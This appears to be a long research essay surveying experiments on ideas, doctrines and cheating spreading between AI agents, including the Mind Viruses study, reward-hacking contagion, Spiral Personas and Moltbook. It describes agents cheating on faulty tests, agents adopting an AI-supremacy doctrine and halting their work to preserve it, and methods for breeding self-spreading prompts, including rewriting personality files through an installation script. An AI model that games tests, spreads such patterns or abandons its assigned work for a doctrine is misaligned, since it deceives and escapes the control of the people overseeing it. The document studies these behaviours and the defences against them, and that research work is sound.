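If only characters have goals, then no goal should persist across characters who don't share it. Suppose a model plays an atheist physicist, a pirate and a tax adviser, and all three work the same creed into their answers. That alone could be a leaked habit, like the preference for heads. But if a filter then blocked the creed's name and all three found new ways to promote it, it would be hard to say whose goal they were serving. A router with a fixed reward might explain it. If researchers could rule that out, the result would be the best evidence yet that a pattern was acting through characters.

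Supporters of this view may explain away whatever happens. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that confirmed that 3 + 5 = 8, denied it and then confirmed it again. They attribute this to a clumsy attempt to play a character with conflicting traits. They say a real exception would be dialogue that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, as when a novelist hides coded messages in the numbers that characters mention. But supporters can always invent a hidden actor or author and attribute any unexpected goal to it. The view is testable only if its supporters say beforehand which character the model is playing and what that character wants.

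The statistical view has a similar weakness. In its simplest form, it implies that a model should favour one outcome over another only if people's writing does. The coin experiment counts against that, because the lean towards heads appeared only after post-training. A defender can correctly reply that post-training changed the distribution. But if "the distribution" means whatever the model ends up writing, no behaviour could conflict with the statistical view.

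A fairer test would apply James's criterion to an agent in a setting unlike any in its training. If the agent repeatedly found ways around obstacles, it would have at least the kind of goal that Shalizi says it lacks. If it kept trying the same thing, or gave up and wrote about something else, the card catalogue would be the better comparison.

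## Copied or rebuilt: experiments on models that pass ideas on

To tell copying from rebuilding, researchers need to know what each model received and passed on, which is much easier to track than it is with people. Several teams have now tracked this for short texts, conversations, doctrines and ways of cheating.

### Chains of models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, set up transmission chains like the ones psychologists run with people. Each chain started with a text written by a person. A model processed the text, then a fresh copy of the same model processed the result, and so on for fifty steps. Depending on the chain, the task was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Six models (all now obsolete), three tasks, 20 starting texts and five runs of each combination made 1,800 chains.

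The team scored every text for toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty. To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score at the end of a chain from its score at the start:

final score = I + s × initial score

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeatedly feeding the results back in would bring all the texts to the same score, I/(1 − s), which is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1, every text ends with the same score wherever it began, and at 0 the differences between texts don't change.

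In the earlier example of a saying with two versions, I was 0.3 and s was 0.6, so the attractor at 75% had a strength of 0.4 per generation. Strength also depends on the length of the chain. If each step closed 5% of the distance to the attractor, the strength would be 0.40 over ten steps and 0.92 over fifty, so a strong attractor may result from many small shifts. As a check, the team estimated the attractors' positions from the first ten steps alone and compared them with the texts after fifty. They judged by eye that the predictions matched the later texts.

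Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. The pull was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost nothing. Across tasks, it was stronger when models continued a text than when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The more freedom a task gave the models, the more their own tendencies shaped the result.

Selection can't explain these changes, because each text had exactly one successor. They must come from how the models rewrote what they read, and this varied by model. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini lengthened them. The effect of a single step often didn't predict later results. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first but more toxic after nine steps.

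These scores measure how a text is written more than the ideas it contains. A sermon's doctrine could be reversed without changing its length or cheerfulness. A straight-line fit also allows for only one attractor, but positivity in the two Llama models ended up in two clusters, much as sharecropping contracts settle on a share of either half or two-thirds.

### Texts that keep coming back

In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues looked for texts that lead whichever model receives them to write something similar. They took three small models and fed each one's output back to it as the next prompt. They counted a text as self-replicating if it appeared at least four times at regular intervals. Qwen, the smallest model, took a median of 13 steps to produce such a text, and TinyDolphin took 21. Mistral, which is more than six times the size of TinyDolphin,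 took 191 steps on average.

In a second experiment, the models shared a small pool of texts and replaced them one at a time. Qwen's and TinyDolphin's texts soon differed only in formatting, with one model adding a space at the start and the other a line break at the end. With all three models, a pool that began with passages from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in several languages became entirely English because TinyDolphin answered everything in English. The models eventually settled on discussing a fault in a web page's code.

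Stenzel and colleagues think this confirms a prediction of meme theory, that some texts become established because they include a request to be repeated. Their examples support only the weaker claim that some texts become established. When they started TinyDolphin and Qwen on random characters, both models were soon repeating polite offers of help, which include no such request. Developers train assistants to reply to almost anything by offering help, so one offer leads to another, and a different starting text would probably have led to the same result.

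One way to test whether a model copies or rebuilds a repeating text would be to change a word in it. If the model kept the new word, it would be copying, and if it went back to the usual one, it would be rebuilding. Mistral seems to have both copied and rebuilt, since it repeated certain phrases exactly but kept swapping synonyms in others.

### Conversations that end in bliss

In 2025 Anthropic described a pattern in conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4 that were given almost no instructions, and called it the "spiritual bliss" attractor. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in an exchange of symbols with hardly any words left.

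One proposed explanation is that each instance replies a little more warmly than the other just did. If warmth rose 5% each turn, it would grow more than elevenfold in fifty turns. Both instances would have had the tendency from the start, so this would be more like contagious laughter than like learning a tune from someone.

Models from other companies also enter this state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models hold 60-message conversations with themselves. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each from a different company, reached the spiritual or symbolic phase before the halfway point and stayed in it. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. The four models that did can't have picked up the state from one another during the experiment, because each talked only to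 itself. They may share it because they learned from much of the same writing, perhaps including reports of Claude's bliss.

Something similar may happen without a partner. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes an experiment in which single models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families had to keep attending to their own processing. The models began to report subjective experience, and their descriptions of it were more alike across the families than their descriptions of other states.

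Researchers have to pair different models to see whether models influence each other. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, first between copies of one model and then between different models. They placed each reply in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together. When copies of the same model debated, their replies ended up in a region characteristic of that model, even when neither copy had a side to defend.

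Each model's score in the mixed debates was how far it moved from its own usual endpoint towards its partner's, with 0 for no movement and 1 for the whole distance. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. The partners' own attractors can't explain that, because the same models did it less when talking to copies of themselves. But most models kept much of their own character, and on average a pair's endpoints were only about 24% closer together than when each model debated itself.

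### Doctrines in a team of six

The fullest test so far is *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which uses that name for ideas or goals that spread because the agents that adopt them behave in ways that pass them on. The team produced such ideas by artificial selection. Another model wrote and rewrote candidate texts, and the team kept the ones that spread best.

In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared programming project. One had instructions to hold and spread a doctrine, and could only send messages. The other five had ordinary instructions, a list of tasks and a private memory file. The researchers tried two harmless doctrines, about the welfare of whales and of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the supremacy of AI over humans and the supremacy of one country.

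At the end, the team told the agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them one last chance to write in their memory files. Another model then scored each file from 0 to 3, and only agents with a 3 counted as infected. For whale welfare, an agent that only repeated a story it had heard scored 1. To score 3, it had to do something like propose its own conservation measures or build a tool. The test therefore measured whether agents had taken up the cause, and an agent that copied the original message perfectly could have failed it.

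The harmless doctrines spread in most of the models. The AI supremacy doctrine spread in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one run, a group of Claude Haiku agents began writing software to translate whale calls. Some Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy stopped their work and wrote scripts to preserve the doctrine, though seriously harmful actions were rare.

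Much of this spread came directly from the first agent. When that agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest, the doctrines usually spread no further. This is a serious weakness if the doctrines are supposed to be replicators, because a replicator's copies must also be able to produce copies.

### Chains of agents without a memory

The second setting tested this directly. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost their context, keeping only what was in their files. Like the OpenClaw agents described earlier, each had a personality file that the software added to its instructions whenever the agent started up. The first agent's personality file contained the pattern. If the first agent infected the second, the second went on to meet a third, and so on.

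Besides doctrines, the team tested patterns that told an agent to do something specific, from saving a harmless advertisement to deleting a user's files. A judge model counted an agent as infected if its files reflected the pattern and were likely to make it spread the pattern at its next meeting. The success rate for these patterns dropped slightly at the second meeting and then stayed roughly constant.

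Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a pattern tends to grow exponentially when its carriers each meet more than 1/*p* agents, where *p* is the probability that a meeting passes the pattern on. Carriers that had saved one of these action patterns in their personality file passed it on 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that had saved it elsewhere. For the pattern to grow this way, the first group would need to meet at least two agents each (1/0.55 ≈ 1.8) and the second at least six (1/0.17 ≈ 5.9).

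| Agents each carrier meets | New carriers at 55% | New carriers at 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 3.30 | 1.02 |

These are averages, and a line that starts with one carrier can still die out by chance. If every carrier meets exactly two agents and succeeds with each 55% of the time, the chance of extinction is (0.45/0.55)², or about 67%. With three meetings it falls to about 15%. The calculation also assumes that carriers keep meeting agents that haven't encountered the pattern. If half the agents they met were immune, the success rate would fall to 27.5%, and each carrier would have to meet at least four agents to produce more than one new carrier on average.

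Most of the difference between 55% and 17% arose before the other agent had a chance to refuse. Agents with the pattern in an ordinary file failed to pass it on properly in 68% of meetings, often because they overlooked it. Agents with it in their personality file failed in 23%. When the first group did make a proper attempt, it succeeded a little over half the time, against about 70% for the second. The spread depended heavily on which files the software read when it started an agent.

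### Which agents resist

The action patterns spread about as well in GPT-5.4 as in Claude Haiku 4.5, so greater capability didn't guarantee resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even with a pattern planted in its personality file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its personality file was empty. As in the team of six, harmful doctrines spread less well than harmless ones, and none of the harmful ones spread in Claude Haiku 4.5.

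Agents without a task were easier to infect. A task protected a group mainly because carriers worked on it instead of passing the pattern on. A strongly defined personality, such as a pirate's, did not protect agents against the action patterns. Agents treated messages with more suspicion when the messages seemed to come through a social network, which may partly explain why the team's trials on a mock network went badly.

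The best protection was a short paragraph in the personality file warning that some agents carried ideas that try to spread themselves, and telling the agent not to comply if asked to do something and pass it on. This cut transmission of the action patterns to almost zero. The team then tried to breed patterns that could get past the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, but after more than 150 attempts none had spread beyond a single meeting. Some agents with the warning persuaded carriers to clean up their own files.

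The team's explanation is that agents kept spreading these patterns only if they contained a clear request to be passed on, which the warning told agents to look for. A subtler pattern might avoid this problem, but the team's breeding method was unlikely to find one.

### The ideology dissolves and the spread continues

The most informative result comes from the chains that carried doctrines. At each step, for up to ten steps, the team checked separately whether an agent's files contained something it was likely to pass on and whether the agent still held the original doctrine. They tested for the doctrine by asking the agent questions on related subjects. An agent that had lost the doctrine could stay in the chain if it was still passing something on.

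In some chains the doctrine faded but the rate of spread did not fall. One began with the rights of AI systems and ended with little more than a custom of acknowledging the next agent and asking it to do the same. In another, a doctrine of American dominance became a reminder that the agents depended on a certain kind of computer. In another, AI supremacy became an offer to be useful while waiting for humans to set the goals.

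Papadopoulos and colleagues identify two causes. Agents were often reluctant to replace their standard personality file, so they blended the doctrine with the file's advice about being helpful. They also put the message into their own words, and each time they tended to leave something out or make the rest more acceptable to themselves.

Other chains kept their doctrine mostly intact for all ten steps. The team had bred these patterns to preserve the doctrine as well as to spread, and the successful ones often included instructions for agents to copy at least part of the text word for word. Gemini 3 Flash often overwrote its personality file with the text. Claude Haiku did this less often but would save and share additional files.

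### What this gives to Sperber and to Dawkins

The dissolving chains look very much like what Sperber described. The agents interpreted the message, produced their own version and passed that on. Their changes moved the message towards what the agents already tended to accept, so they weren't random. If the team had looked only at the high rate of spread, they might have concluded that the doctrine was replicating well.

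The style of the texts also supports Sperber. Many of the patterns the team bred used the same odd vocabulary of resonance, nodes, consciousness and survival through memory, whatever their subject. Most of these themes were about as common when the team asked for new texts that had not gone through selection, and several other models produced them too. The themes did help some harmful patterns spread, and steering two models along an internal direction linked to them made the models contact other agents more often. But they came mostly from what models tend to write when someone asks for a self-spreading idea, rather than from selection. The chatbot personas that Lopez described use similar language, so the resemblance between two such personas is weak evidence that one descends from the other.

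The chains with exact copying fit Dawkins's account. In these chains, the later text resembles the earlier one because an agent copied it, and the information comes from the original, so all three of Sperber's conditions hold. The text stays stable because it includes a request for exact copying and the agents comply, which provides the explanation of stability that Sperber found missing in memetics.

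The patterns also varied in ways that selection could act on. The team ran the action patterns through 20 meetings, this time deleting every file except the personality file. Two of the four patterns stayed almost unchanged. The other two accumulated changes, and some of the changed versions spread better than the originals when the team tested them separately. Successful changes included softer wording and a growing list of the agents that had passed the text on. With 50 trials for each version, a difference of a few percentage points could be luck. The agents that made the changes also understood what the text was for, so some of the improvement may be due to their own editing. Even so, the patterns are replicators in the narrow sense that copies derive from earlier copies and have features that affect how many copies there are.

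Dawkins's account doesn't hold for the doctrine. In the chains where the doctrine dissolved, its loss didn't slow the spread, so selection for spreading alone would not have favored keeping it. The doctrine survived best where the experimenters had deliberately selected for it, or where it was part of a block of text that agents copied whole. Word-for-word copying meets Okasha's condition because all the parts of the pattern reach the next agent together. When agents paraphrase, they can keep the request to pass something on but drop the doctrine.

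It is less clear what was still spreading late in a dissolving chain. It may have been a reduced form of the original pattern, or agents that start with no memory and little to do may tend to leave notes and encourage others to do the same, whatever they have just read. Starting some chains with an ordinary friendly message and judging them by the same standard would show how much of the spread depends on the original pattern.

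### Cheating that spreads through example

None of this requires a text with instructions to pass it on. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents cheat after seeing other agents do it, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test and required agents to report it if they couldn't complete the task.

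In the main model he studied, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

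In the experiment where Vaid checked for copying, every cheater had written original code, even though this looks like copying. Agents could also start cheating with no example to follow. When he gave agents working alone one extra sentence, which said that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. These models could already cheat, and the sentence may only have made cheating seem permissible.

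Most agents also followed a cheat that the record marked as rejected, so permission isn't the whole explanation. The example still showed them that a certain method would pass the test. Agents followed real cheats by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but followed cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. So the features of an example affect whether others follow it, which is one of the two things a replicator needs. The other is descent, and here at most the method was passed down, not the code.

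The habit of cheating carried over much less when the example was no longer in the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. The patterns in *Mind Viruses* survived a change of context because agents had written them down in full, whereas a tendency to cheat seems to depend more on having the example in context.

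Warnings worked less well here than in *Mind Viruses*. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the earlier cheat, and 82% cheated if the record showed that it had. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a sign of what the group allows. A warning about self-spreading ideas might not help either, since the cheat in this experiment could spread without anyone asking agents to pass it on.

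### Traits that pass without a message

A trait can also pass between models without any statement or example of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave one model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything obviously connected to the preference and trained a second model on the rest. The second model acquired the same preference. This worked when both models started from the same weights, but generally not when they were of different kinds.

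Later work suggests that training isn't always necessary. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment by Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) in which agents' preferences for certain animals shifted after harmless-looking conversations that contained specially chosen text. Neither agent needs to notice that anything has passed between them.

In subliminal learning, the second model's preference comes from the first, so there is a line of descent. This isn't rebuilding in Sperber's usual sense, because the second model doesn't interpret a message and fill in what is missing. The preference is an odd sort of meme, since the numbers that carry it are meaningless to a person and have little effect on a different kind of model. It may therefore spread only to models closely related to the first. Among those models, though, it has an advantage over the patterns in *Mind Viruses*, because the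 text contains no request that a warned agent could recognise and refuse.

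## Do such patterns spread and adapt outside the laboratory?

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted a pattern and recorded which agent passed it to which. Nobody keeps such records on the open internet, so most of the evidence there comes from posts by people and chatbots. The best-documented case is the Spiral Personas, Lopez's name for chatbot characters that claim to have awakened and keep bringing up spirals, recursion and consciousness.

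### Spiral Personas

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez went through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She searched and took notes by hand, in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work.

Lopez put together a typical history from these accounts. In April 2025 a ChatGPT user reports that the chatbot has awakened. In May the user introduces the persona on several forums, along with a long manifesto it has written. In June the two start a project, such as a website, a discussion group or a campaign for AI rights. By July the persona writes nearly every comment and the user pastes them in. The order and timing varied a good deal. She thought many cases were benign but most were harmful, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs.

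Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few over the next few months and a surge at the start of April. She mainly suspected an update on 27 March. GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model behind most of the cases, had been available since May 2024, so its release can't explain the surge. The surge also began before OpenAI released an unusually flattering version on 28 April, which many people blamed, and before a feature introduced on 10 April let ChatGPT remember past conversations, though users said that feature contributed. In *Spiralware*, a retrospective written about a year later, Pollak still considers the memory feature and the model's flattery the likely causes.

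Users passed personas on through two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt that gets a model to play this kind of character. A "spore" is a more detailed file describing one particular persona, so that someone can restart it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Users and their personas designed seeds for this purpose and tested them before posting. When Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, they worked about half the time.

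Seeds are the best evidence of descent. If a user pastes one in and the resulting persona writes another, the later text derives from the earlier one. In the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed. But she thought the major themes had arisen independently in most cases, because users were upset and suspected theft when they found other people posting what they took to be their own insights.

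Lopez's count has since grown to about 10,000 cases recorded in 2025 across Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X, according to *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026). TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* describes similar findings by the nonprofit CivAI. Most of the cases CivAI examined seem to have begun with GPT-4o, but users had carried personas over to later ChatGPT models and to rival chatbots such as Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Roughly three in ten personas went on to organise a project.

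### The missing comparison group

Lopez looked for accounts that fitted a pattern, then used features of that pattern to find more of them. She considered alchemical symbols, for example, a good sign of a Spiral Persona. The cases may therefore look more alike than they are. Her search would probably have missed a persona that recruited its user to promote a diet or a trading scheme, and it would also have missed anyone who never posted in public.

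The same problem affects her list of who is most at risk, which includes heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, people with mental illness or brain injuries, and people interested in mysticism. To know how well an interest in mysticism predicts a Spiral Persona, we'd need to know how common that interest is among similar people who talked to GPT-4o for weeks without encountering one, and nobody has assembled that comparison group.

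Ten thousand similar cases could arise even if none of the users involved had ever heard of another. Lopez estimated that ChatGPT had 190 million daily users and that GPT-4o handled 65% of their queries, which is about 124 million people a day. Ten thousand cases would be about one for every 12,000 of them. That many would occur if one user in 12,000 were inclined to keep asking a chatbot about its inner life and GPT-4o tended to answer such people in much the same way.

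### A common source or a chain of copies

There is good evidence that GPT-4o tended to answer this way. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), raters graded conversations in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 responded to a user with delusional ideas. One rater noted that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and asked the user to "stay with me". Another wrote that GPT-5 had calmed the user's more delusional impulses and avoided claiming consciousness. These are individual raters' impressions, and one rater first thought GPT-5 was feeding the delusion, then decided on a closer reading that it was repeating itself in elaborate language.

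*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) summarises conversations in which AI sentience was a recurring theme. In one, much of the pattern also came from the user, who gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence. In another, the user cited articles and acquaintances' testimony against the chatbot's claims. The chatbot dismissed all of this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others were suppressing. Dennett thought that conspiracy theories survive because they come with this kind of answer to contrary evidence. But in this case the answer need not have been passed on with the belief, since a model trained on enough thrillers can generate it independently.

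Lopez noticed that a few personas opposed the belief system she calls Spiralism, and that these personas seemed to mirror their users' opinions. When readers asked why people posted on the personas' behalf, she attributed it partly to altruism and curiosity, but also to an inflated sense of importance that the chatbot had encouraged.

A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* traced GPT-4o's habits to its training. Models have plenty of vaguely spiritual prose to learn from, and some users find it extremely engaging. If developers reward a model for engagement or users' approval, it will easily learn to produce such prose whenever a conversation is heading that way. Learning to steer conversations in that direction would be harder, and the commenter thought GPT-4o could not yet change users' personalities over months to make them more receptive. In this explanation, a kind of selection acts on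 the model's weights during training, and the seeds and spores would play little part in producing the habits.

All of these could be true together, and it helps to ask how much each contributes. Suppose *s* cases begin independently each week, when a receptive user meets a suitable model, and each week's cases lead to *R* times as many new ones the week after through seeds and posts. Then:

new cases next week = s + R × new cases this week

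If *R* is less than 1, the weekly number of cases settles at *s*/(1 − *R*). With 100 independent starts a week (*s* = 100) and *R* = 0.5, it settles at 200, half of them due to earlier cases. The pattern is spreading, but it depends on a supply of independent starts. If the supply stops, the next three weeks bring 100, 50 and 25 cases. If *R* were 1.2, the number would keep growing without any independent starts.

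OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 came close to this experiment. Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably that month, although some new cases still appeared. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. When OpenAI finally retired it in February 2026, users protested again, sending thousands of messages during a live interview with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (Fortune, 2026). The commenter who blamed training believed that new cases had stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone.

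That suggests an *R* below 1. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) cites reporting by The Verge that many Spiralist accounts drew little or no engagement, which also suggests a low *R*, since a post that nobody reads can't recruit anyone. But the commenter gave no figures, and GPT-4o sustained personas more easily than other models did, so its retirement may have lowered *R* as well as *s*. According to Loupia's August 2026 headline, the belief is gaining more and more followers, but the 10,000 cases are from the year before. The most likely explanation is that one model's habits produced most cases among receptive users, and seeds and spores added a smaller number through copying.

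### Predictions for late 2026

Douglas tried to make the comparison with parasites testable. A parasite that spreads through close contact does badly if it disables its host too soon, while one that can survive in soil or water loses less by doing so. Douglas therefore expected a chatbot persona in a private, long-term relationship with a user to become fairly harmless, because the user has to stay well enough to keep coming back. A pattern that spreads through training data can do more damage, because the user only has to upload a manifesto once. Getting better at spreading one way tends to make a parasite worse at spreading in others, so the patterns should specialise.

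In February 2026 Douglas drew four predictions from this and proposed checking the first in late 2026. Finding the same dynamics, appearance and audience then would be evidence against strong selection. Finding individual personas using several routes at once would count against the parasite comparison.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a check. Some existing evidence bears on the predictions, though less directly than a new survey would.

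| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Distinct strains emerge, each suited to one route or audience | Writers in 2026 still describe a single movement, and the documented personas mix routes |
| Behaviour such as seeking continuity and advocating AI rights stays stable, while imagery changes | The behaviour recurs, but so do the spirals, mirrors and flames |
| Patterns find ways round countermeasures within months | Lopez found personas conversing in an encoded form, but in 2025 |
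| Harm divides into very mild and severe cases, with fewer in between | No measurements |

The first two rows go mildly against Douglas, but the evidence for them is weak because articles written in 2026 mostly describe people who met their personas in 2025. An article about "Spiralism" is also unlikely to include a strain that has dropped the spirals. For the third row, Douglas wanted to know whether any evasion came from careful reasoning or from selection among variants. An encoded conversation between two personas looks more like careful reasoning.

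Douglas also allowed that there might not have been time for strains to separate. Suppose a new strain starts with 1% of cases and leaves 10% more successors per generation than the others. If a generation takes two weeks, there have been about 21 since February, and the strain would now have roughly 7% of cases, which few observers would have noticed. If a generation takes three days, there have been about a hundred, and the strain would have over 99%. Douglas guessed only that generations last days to weeks. Until somebody measures how long they last, we can't tell from continued uniformity whether selection is weak or just slow.

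Douglas listed other reasons why the predictions might fail. People can freely combine pieces of different prompts, so strains may not stay separate. Companies also replace their models every few months, which may favour patterns that work on many models or may wipe most patterns out. Some personas did move from GPT-4o to Gemini, Claude and other models, but with users' help.

### Moltbook

Chatbot personas need people to spread their text, but on Moltbook agents could in principle do it themselves. The forum, modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents were meant to post and vote, though people could watch. Much of the early reporting linked the site to OpenClaw, a framework whose agents keep their character in an editable file. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) gives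 a later figure of over two million. Far fewer agents were active, and Papadopoulos and colleagues put the number interacting at its peak in the tens of thousands. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises a study by Zhang and colleagues, who argued that the interactions behind agents' stories on Moltbook were shallow. Moltbook had at first looked like an ideal place for a creed to spread, because agents appeared to be producing their own stories about religion, government and identity. But models left to talk to themselves often arrive at spiritual subjects anyway, as Claude did in its "spiritual bliss" conversations, so a religious theme on Moltbook may have little to do with one agent persuading another.

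It is also uncertain whether the ideas came from agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined the episodes that had attracted the most attention and found that none had begun with a clearly autonomous agent, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the site as having no human users in the loop. Material that people had seeded also tended to fade as the agents replied to it. Security researchers had found an exposed database that let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

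In another study summarised in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, Williams and Ferdinand found that nearly all active agents were connected within a day, which should have helped a contagious idea spread. They also found much less back-and-forth than on Reddit or Bluesky, which suggests that the agents were mostly broadcasting. In terms of the rule of thumb from *Mind Viruses*, each carrier could reach many agents but had only a small chance of passing anything on at each contact. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the whole site was a superficial imitation of human social media.

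*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, provides the clearest evidence of social learning. After receiving many upvotes on a post, agents posted more, and their next posts drifted from their declared personas. They also converged on each community's customs and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts made later replies in a thread more hostile, though agents usually withdrew from quarrels instead of escalating them. This behavior resembles the transmission biases of dual inheritance theory, with upvotes serving as a form of prestige. It is also a problem for a creed that relies on a stable persona, because agents kept to their personas less as they interacted more.

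Papadopoulos and colleagues searched real Moltbook activity for the kind of self-spreading pattern they had bred in the laboratory. They found several attempts, but no evidence that any had been very successful. They also built their own version of the site, nicknamed Clawstagram, and tried to breed patterns that could spread through its posts. The method that had worked in private conversations failed there. Agents were more suspicious of what they read, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. Even when a post infected an agent, that agent's reposts were too diluted to infect any others.

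Papadopoulos and colleagues had moderate success with one model, Gemini 3 Flash, by combining persuasion with an ordinary computer virus. A post persuaded agents to run an installation script, which overwrote their personality files with the pattern. Because the script does the copying, the pattern can spread to an agent that is merely careless about what it installs. The researchers add that someone who wants to promote an idea on such a site could more easily flood it with automated posts.

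These negative results come from one short-lived site and a few models, and they are weaker evidence about agents that work together towards a shared goal. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, considers it plausible that memes, rather than whole agents, multiplied when a group of OpenAI agents adopted a shared goal from one another's messages in the summer of 2026.

### The slow route through training data

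Many Spiralist manifestos are explicitly written for AI models as well as people. Lopez found that their purpose was often to get Spiralism into the training text of the next generation of models. That doesn't require human readers, which may be why some believers kept posting when almost no one responded.

For a pattern to spread through model training, its text has to reach a later model's training data, the text has to change how that model behaves, and the change has to lead people or agents to publish more such text. Experiments have tested the second step. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that varied in how it portrayed AI. Adding documents about AI systems that misbehave made the models behave worse in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved systems reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to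 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

So writing about AI can shape later AI, even when the writers aren't believers. The Pangolin experiment showed that a model can pick up a behaviour from descriptions alone, so articles warning about Spiralism might help to teach it. But Spiralist writing would make up a much smaller share of the training data than the documents Tice and colleagues tested, whose share they deliberately increased. If 10,000 Spiralists had each published 100,000 words, the total would be a billion, or about one part in 15,000 of a corpus of 15 trillion words. Small quantities may still matter, because research on data poisoning, which Douglas cites, found that the number of doctored documents needed to plant a behaviour doesn't grow with the size of the corpus. However, planting a narrow response to a particular trigger is easier than giving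 a model a new outlook.

It is also hard to show that a later model learned Spiralism from these posts. According to TechRepublic, Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training text ends in August 2024, before the phenomenon took off. That model must have put the character together from older material, perhaps with help from the prompt. Papadopoulos and colleagues found the related vocabulary of resonance, nodes and persistence in nearly every model they asked for self-spreading ideas, with Llama 3.3 as the notable exception. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, too early to have been trained on posts from 2025. Its exception is weaker evidence that the other models learned the vocabulary from those posts, given that Gemma behaved similarly without them.

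Lopez recommended that developers remove Spiralist material from training data. Douglas agreed, but expected filters to favour variants that avoid the telltale symbols. Such variants would adapt much more slowly than seeds. Someone who writes a seed can test it on a model in a minute and fix whatever doesn't work, but someone who writes a manifesto has to wait for a company to train a new model, and even then can't tell whether the manifesto was in the training text or had any effect.

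## Is a learned ideology one thing inside a model?

An ideology could act as an agent inside a model only if its parts worked together. A model that writes like a Marxist about rent, wages and religion might have learned Marxism as a connected structure, where changing one part affects the others, or it might have learned three separate habits, one for each topic. Both could produce the same text, so researchers have to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

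Joseph and colleagues treat an ideology as a network. They expect it to concern a particular area of social life, keep a stable core as it changes, belong to a group but not to everyone, and consist of ideas that its holders think fit together. A single model can't meet the group condition by itself, but its internal representation of an ideology could have a stable core and parts that fit together.

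### Finding a direction

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each list. We can treat each list as the coordinates of a point. If conservative text tends to produce points on one side and liberal text on the other, the line from one group to the other is a direction.

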